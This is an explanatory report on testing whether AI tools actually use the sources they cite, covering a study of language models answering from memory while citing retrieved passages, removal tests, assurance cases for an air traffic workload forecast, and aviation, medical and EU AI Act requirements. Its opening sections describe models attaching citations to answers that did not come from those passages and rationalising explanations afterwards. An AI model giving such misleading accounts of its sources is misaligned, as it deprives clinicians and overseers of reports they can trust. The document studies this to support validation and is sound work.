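Suppose a hospital gives its tool a protocol that recommends seven days of antibiotics. The model also learned "seven days" in training, so it could give the right answer and cite the protocol without using it. Nobody would notice until the hospital changed the protocol to five days and the tool kept recommending seven.

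Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They gave six language models 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. When an answer contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the passages, they replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the new answer contained the false number, it came from the passages, and if it contained the original number, it came from memory. They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither.

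| Model (billions of parameters) | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where an answer came from. Most answers did come from the passages, but the exact rates depend on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. An implausible date seems to make the model fall back on memory, so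 the smaller changes probably give a better estimate for ordinary use. All six models are small by 2026 standards.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the memory answers without editing the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance. The researchers argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true in normal use, but it doesn't explain this result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the passages cited for memory answers contained the date in the answer, because the researchers had replaced it. The software missed this contradiction, which a direct comparison of the dates would have caught.

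Removing passages did little better. Leave-one-out scores separated the two kinds of answer with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. If two passages give the same date, or the model has also memorised it, removing one passage changes little, regardless of where the answer came from.

The best method, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's probabilities for the disputed date when it had all the passages and when it had none. But this mainly detects whether the model has memorised the date. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the date without any passages in 220 cases, and in 191 of them it still followed the edited text when given it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained a classifier to judge whether an answer came from memory or the supplied text. When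 either source was enough to produce the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the text.

A low removal (leave-one-out) score is poor evidence that an answer came from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that counts a source as used if it has at least an average share of all the positive scores. If no source has a positive score, the rule assumes that the model relied mainly on memory. It could therefore attribute a patient's allergy to memory, even though the model could only have learned of it from the patient's record. If any score is positive, at least one source must have an average share or more, so the rule will count a source as used even when every score is negligible.

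Replacing a fact is a better test. The hospital can change "seven days" to "five days" in the protocol and check whether the advice changes to match. It has to change every copy, including those in headings. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates of answers from memory. The model may also detect the conflict. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model output the false value along with an objection and the true value. A hospital might welcome such a warning, so it should record these answers separately.

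A tool's written explanation of its answer needs the same kind of test. Kang and colleagues point out that such an explanation is more model output with the same limitations, and Abbas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models rationalise their answers afterwards. If the tool's explanation for choosing azithromycin is the patient's penicillin allergy, the analyst removes every mention of the allergy, including any in the explanation, and generates a new answer. If the tool now recommends amoxicillin, the result supports the explanation. If it still recommends azithromycin, something else was enough to produce that advice, and the analyst can remove other entries to find it. This second result shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that it is false, because the allergy may still have contributed.

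## Using the results as evidence for approval and deployment

After its removal tests, an organisation still has to decide whether staff should use the tool, and may have to convince a regulator. Safety engineers usually set out the reasons in an assurance case. The case starts from a claim that the tool is acceptably safe for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. An assessor can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

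### An assurance case for a workload forecast

Suppose an air traffic service wants its supervisors to use a forecast like Henderson and colleagues' when they decide whether to call in another controller. The main claim is that the forecast is acceptably safe for this purpose in one sector during the day. It depends on at least five smaller claims:

- The forecast is accurate enough, including in busy traffic.
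- It responds to the aircraft that controllers must manage.
- It gives supervisors enough time to act.
- Supervisors interpret it correctly and can manage when it fails.
- The service will notice if it becomes less accurate.

Removal tests provide evidence mainly for the second claim. A model could pass every removal test and still fail on the third claim, because a forecast for the next ten minutes leaves little time to find a controller who is on a break.

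The table sets out the second claim in full, with invented test results.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The workload forecast responds to the aircraft that controllers must manage |
| Scope | One version of the model, one sector, daytime traffic |
| Evidence | No failures in 300 independent scenarios, so the failure rate is probably below 1%; the same tests caught every deliberately faulty copy of the model |
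| Assumptions | The controllers' labels are right; deleting aircraft doesn't mislead the model; the scenarios resemble the traffic the tool will meet |
| Strongest challenge | A model that can't recognise conflicts could also satisfy the claim |

The challenge is serious. Suppose a model processes each aircraft in the invented three-aircraft scene separately and has learned that aircraft like B usually need three clearances. It predicts one clearance for A, three for B and one for C, which add up to the correct total. Removing A lowers the predicted total by one, which is enough to pass the sensitivity test suggested earlier for an aircraft that clearly adds work. The model also passes when an aircraft that needs no instructions is removed, because its prediction doesn't change, and it fails only the test for conflicting pairs.

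The service should therefore claim instead that the forecast responds to the aircraft controllers must manage and to the conflicts between them. It can then cite the results for pairs as separate evidence. If the model fails on pairs, the service has to improve it or argue that the forecast is still useful even though the model doesn't recognise conflicts.

The assumptions also need evidence, such as the comparison between deleting an aircraft and moving it, and a record showing that the controllers chose their labels before seeing any scores.

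### What regulators and standards require

Aviation guidance comes closest to asking for attribution in a concept paper on machine learning by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the second issue in March 2024. EASA asks developers to identify who, besides the operators, needs explanations, describe what each group needs, and document the methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

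Removal scores could help with all three, but EASA doesn't require them. It gives heat maps for image networks as an illustrative example of a method that explains single outputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes open. EASA also treats assurance of the model's performance and intended behaviour as a prerequisite, so good explanations can't make up for poor accuracy tests.

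The concept paper isn't binding, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which extends the paper to more AI techniques and to systems that may operate without a person present. The consultation ran until 12 August.

EASA is also writing rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains what EASA calls "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as listing explainability, technical robustness and human oversight among the framework's elements. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to them and a second proposal, applying the framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. An air traffic service can prepare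 for these rules but doesn't have to comply with them yet.

An air traffic service already has to comply with the EU regulation on air traffic management. Before changing its equipment, it must assess the safety of the whole change, including procedures and people. The UK kept this regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, so it also applies to London Middle Sector. The regulation requires a safe outcome, and attribution is one way to support part of the safety argument.

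How much evidence a tool needs depends on how people use its output. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If an organisation relies on unchecked output for safety-related work, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Planners who use the workload model to compare airspace designs could check its suggestions in a simulator. A supervisor with ten minutes to act can't do that, so the same model would need stronger evidence for operational use.

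ED-324/ARP6983, a joint aviation standard from the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE, gives guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication. EUROCAE also plans a document of supporting information, targeted for June 2027. Following such a standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. Because the standard concerns the development process, removal results would most naturally support verification of the trained model.

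The UK Civil Aviation Authority bases its approach to AI on five principles that the government proposed in 2023 for all regulators, one of which is appropriate transparency and explainability. The principles don't prescribe a method or define "appropriate", so the service has to argue how much explanation its tool needs.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2024, covers safety-related systems in road vehicles that use AI and calls for an assurance argument. The developer of a path predictor could use removal tests to support a claim that parked cars outside the vehicle's lane don't change its path. The assurance argument would still need evidence about braking, sensor faults and everything else that affects road safety.

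Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. The principles include assessing how clinician and model perform together, testing in clinically relevant conditions, and giving users clear information. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A removal score is unlikely to meet that condition alone, because it can show that a kidney test changed the recommended dose but not the medical reason, which the clinician also needs.

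The EU AI Act has the widest scope. It requires high-risk systems to have suitable accuracy and robustness, automatic logging, and enough information for users to interpret the output. Attribution might help with interpretation, but the Act doesn't name a method. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

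How the EU AI Act applies also depends on the type of product. It applies directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, but mainly through sector-specific law for civil aviation and motor vehicles (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

| Rule or guidance | Binding in October 2026? | Tools covered | Attribution or outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK air traffic management regulation | Yes | Changes to a service's equipment, procedures or staff | Outcome: a safe change |
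| EASA concept paper | No | Safety-related machine learning in aviation | Explanations, by a method the developer chooses |
| EASA proposed rules | No | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Outcomes, including explainability |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | Aeronautical systems that use machine learning | A development and assurance process |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority principles | No | AI in UK aviation | Outcome: appropriate transparency |
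| ISO/PAS 8800 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | Safety-related AI in road vehicles | Outcome: a supported assurance argument |
| Medical machine-learning principles | No | Medical devices | Outcomes for patients and users |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | High-risk systems, some through sector law | Outcome: output that users can interpret |

### Explanations for assessors and for operators

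EASA distinguishes the explanations that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that operators need while using the system. The first group wants to know how inputs affect outputs, where the model stops working and whether it is biased. Operators, such as controllers and supervisors, need to understand a particular output and anticipate what the system will do. EASA proposes to judge explanations for operators by whether they are understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid.

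In an early EASA project with the company Daedalean, a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, as Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported. Its training pictures included a helicopter with a rotor pylon shaped rather like a cone. An engineer can use that information to choose better training pictures, but a pilot looking at the warning needs to know within seconds whether there is an aircraft ahead.

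For the lowest level of assistance, EASA's concept paper adds no requirements for operator explanations beyond existing human-factors guidance. The additional requirements start when a system helps people make decisions. A display that only forecasts the number of clearances would probably fall into the lowest level, while one that recommends calling in a controller would probably need explanations for the supervisor. Developers and assessors may need explanations for both displays.

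Evidence for one kind of explanation doesn't carry over to the other. Suppose the workload model passes every removal test, and the service shows the scores on the supervisor's display. The scores are faithful to the model, but they could still mislead the supervisor. In the three-aircraft scene, a supervisor might add them up and expect seven clearances when the forecast is five. Or the supervisor might reroute A to save three clearances, although A's score doesn't predict the effect of rerouting it.

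To test the display, the service could give one group of supervisors the forecast alone and another group the forecast with scores. Both groups would work through the same scenarios, some with faulty forecasts, and the service would compare the groups' staffing decisions and how long they took. Asking supervisors whether they liked the scores isn't enough, since people often trust explanations too much.

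A successful trial doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the model, so the assessor still needs the removal tests. A display that highlighted whichever aircraft were closest together would look sensible, and might improve decisions, without revealing anything about the model.

### What other kinds of validation find

| Method | A fault it can find | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by scenario type | Forecasts are much too low in thunderstorms | The model gets the right number for the wrong reason |
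| Removal tests | Forecasts depend on aircraft that have already left | Every forecast is too high by the same amount |
| Simulation | Supervisors wait for the forecast during an emergency | The model relies on a pattern absent from simulated traffic |
| Trial alongside live operations | Exit levels arrive two minutes late | Staff misread the forecast |
| Monitoring in service | Staff gradually stop checking the traffic themselves | A rare fault that hasn't happened yet |

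An average error can hide a failure in one kind of traffic. If a model is off by one clearance in each of 900 ordinary scenarios and by six in each of 100 scenarios with thunderstorms, its average error is only 1.5 clearances. Listing the errors by scenario type exposes the problem, while removal tests may miss it if the model receives no weather data. But accuracy figures alone can't show whether the model responds to conflicts or depends on a summer pattern.

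Simulation lets the service rehearse emergencies that rarely appear in its records. The service can also run the same traffic twice, once with the forecast and once without, to compare how supervisors behave. But the simulator's designers decide how the traffic develops, and if they don't reproduce the timetable that the model has learned to rely on, the simulation can't reveal that dependence.

In a trial alongside live operations, the tool receives real data but staff don't see its output. This exposes problems that may not show up in historical data, such as late or missing updates. The trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the forecasts start to influence the traffic. It should therefore continue until it has covered the conditions in which the service wants to use the tool, including winter if the approval covers the whole year.

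The accuracy figures are harder to interpret once staff act on the forecasts. Suppose the tool predicts 14 clearances, a supervisor holds some aircraft outside the sector, and the controller issues only eight. The log records an error of six, although the warning may have been correct. A model retrained on that record would learn to predict eight the next time, and the supervisor might get no warning. The service needs to record what the supervisor did, then either exclude such cases from training or model the effect of the action.

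Removal tests can help here because they don't need the true number of clearances. The service could remove departed aircraft from one recorded scenario per hour and count a failure whenever the forecast changes too much. With 13 hours a day, this gives 91 scenarios a week. If the usual failure rate is 1% and the scenarios are independent, setting an alarm at four or more failures a week would give about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold to five would reduce that to about 11%. An alarm would then be a reason to investigate, even if average accuracy hadn't changed.

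### Records that let someone repeat the work

Another assessor should be able to rerun the tests and get the same scores. For example, Henderson and colleagues report two different sizes for their test set, and a saved list of scenarios would show which is right.

| What to record | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the file, the training data and software versions, and every network if the tool averages several |
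| Removal method | What the analyst deleted or replaced, and which edges, counts and averages the software recalculated |
| Score | The output measured, the formula, the tolerance and the noise floor |
| Random variation | All seeds, the number of runs and the rule for repeating a run |
| Scenarios | The complete inputs, how the analyst chose them, and any that the analyst excluded |
| Expectations | Each controller's labels and reasons, with proof that they came before the model's results |
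| Results | Every output, including failures, repeated tests and changes to labels |

Failures matter as much as passes in the record, because an assessor who sees only 300 passes can't tell whether the analyst ran 300 scenarios or ran 340 and left out 40 failures.

An assessor should first rerun some of the recorded scenarios. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones by more than rounding errors or known random variation, the record is incomplete or the software has changed. The assessor should then choose new scenarios to run, because rerunning the old ones checks the calculations but not whether the original scenarios were selected fairly.

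A hospital that rents a language model may never receive the model file, and the supplier might replace the model without changing its name. The contract should fix the version and require notice of changes. The hospital can also send the model the same few records every day and check whether its probabilities for a few fixed answers have changed. A sudden change would suggest that the earlier test results no longer apply.

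The service also needs to keep records once the tool is in use. EASA's concept paper recommends recording enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an incident, along with the system's interactions with its user. If the service keeps each complete snapshot and the exact model version, an investigator can later delete an aircraft from the snapshot and run the forecast again. That would help explain why the forecast was low, but it wouldn't show whether the supervisor read or believed it, so the record of interactions matters too.

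### When to repeat the tests

Retraining the model, even on the same data, requires repeating all the removal tests, because versions trained from different seeds can rely on different inputs. The service can reuse the controllers' labels if the airspace and procedures haven't changed, except those for scenarios that developers used to improve the model.

EASA's proposed rules would make it easier to keep test results current. According to Halldale, EASA doesn't intend to let certified systems keep learning while in operation. Developers would train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Without that restriction, the model could change after every shift, and the test results would always apply to an earlier version.

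A change of airspace requires new tests even if the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the old scenarios would produce the same scores, but those scenarios no longer resemble the traffic. Suppose a new route brings descending flights into the sector from the west. Controllers have to label scenes containing that route, and the analyst has to test the model on them before the service relies on its forecasts there. No recorded traffic will exist before the route opens, so the first tests have to use simulation. The model then has to run for a period in which staff don't act on its forecasts.

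A table in EASA's concept paper lists the requirements that apply again when a developer reuses a model. To move a model to a new installation, the developer needs new data and has to recheck the limits of the model's operating conditions and the explanation methods. If the model is used for a new application, nearly all the requirements apply again, including identifying who needs explanations. Moving the workload model to a neighbouring sector is probably similar to a new installation if the inputs stay the same. Giving it to controllers as a conflict warning would be a new application.

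New hardware usually needs less work. EASA doesn't expect the choice of explanation methods to change, though developers must check the installed model again. Suppose the new hardware changes removal scores by at most 0.2 clearances, and a test has a tolerance of 0.5. A previous result of 0.25 would still pass, but a test that gave 0.4 needs to be rerun because its result could now exceed the tolerance. Interactions between pairs of inputs could change by up to twice as much, so they need a wider margin.

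The service should agree on these triggers before deployment, when nobody has a reason to argue that a particular change is too small to matter. The triggers should include unplanned changes, such as a traffic mix outside the tested range. An update could also bring an older tool under the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which, according to Mondaq, will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates.

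In the US, the FDA can authorise a medical-device maker's planned changes to a model in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass. These tests could include removal tests. The plan would have to specify how the maker obtains fresh cases for each version, because otherwise the model could gradually improve on the test set without becoming safer for patients.
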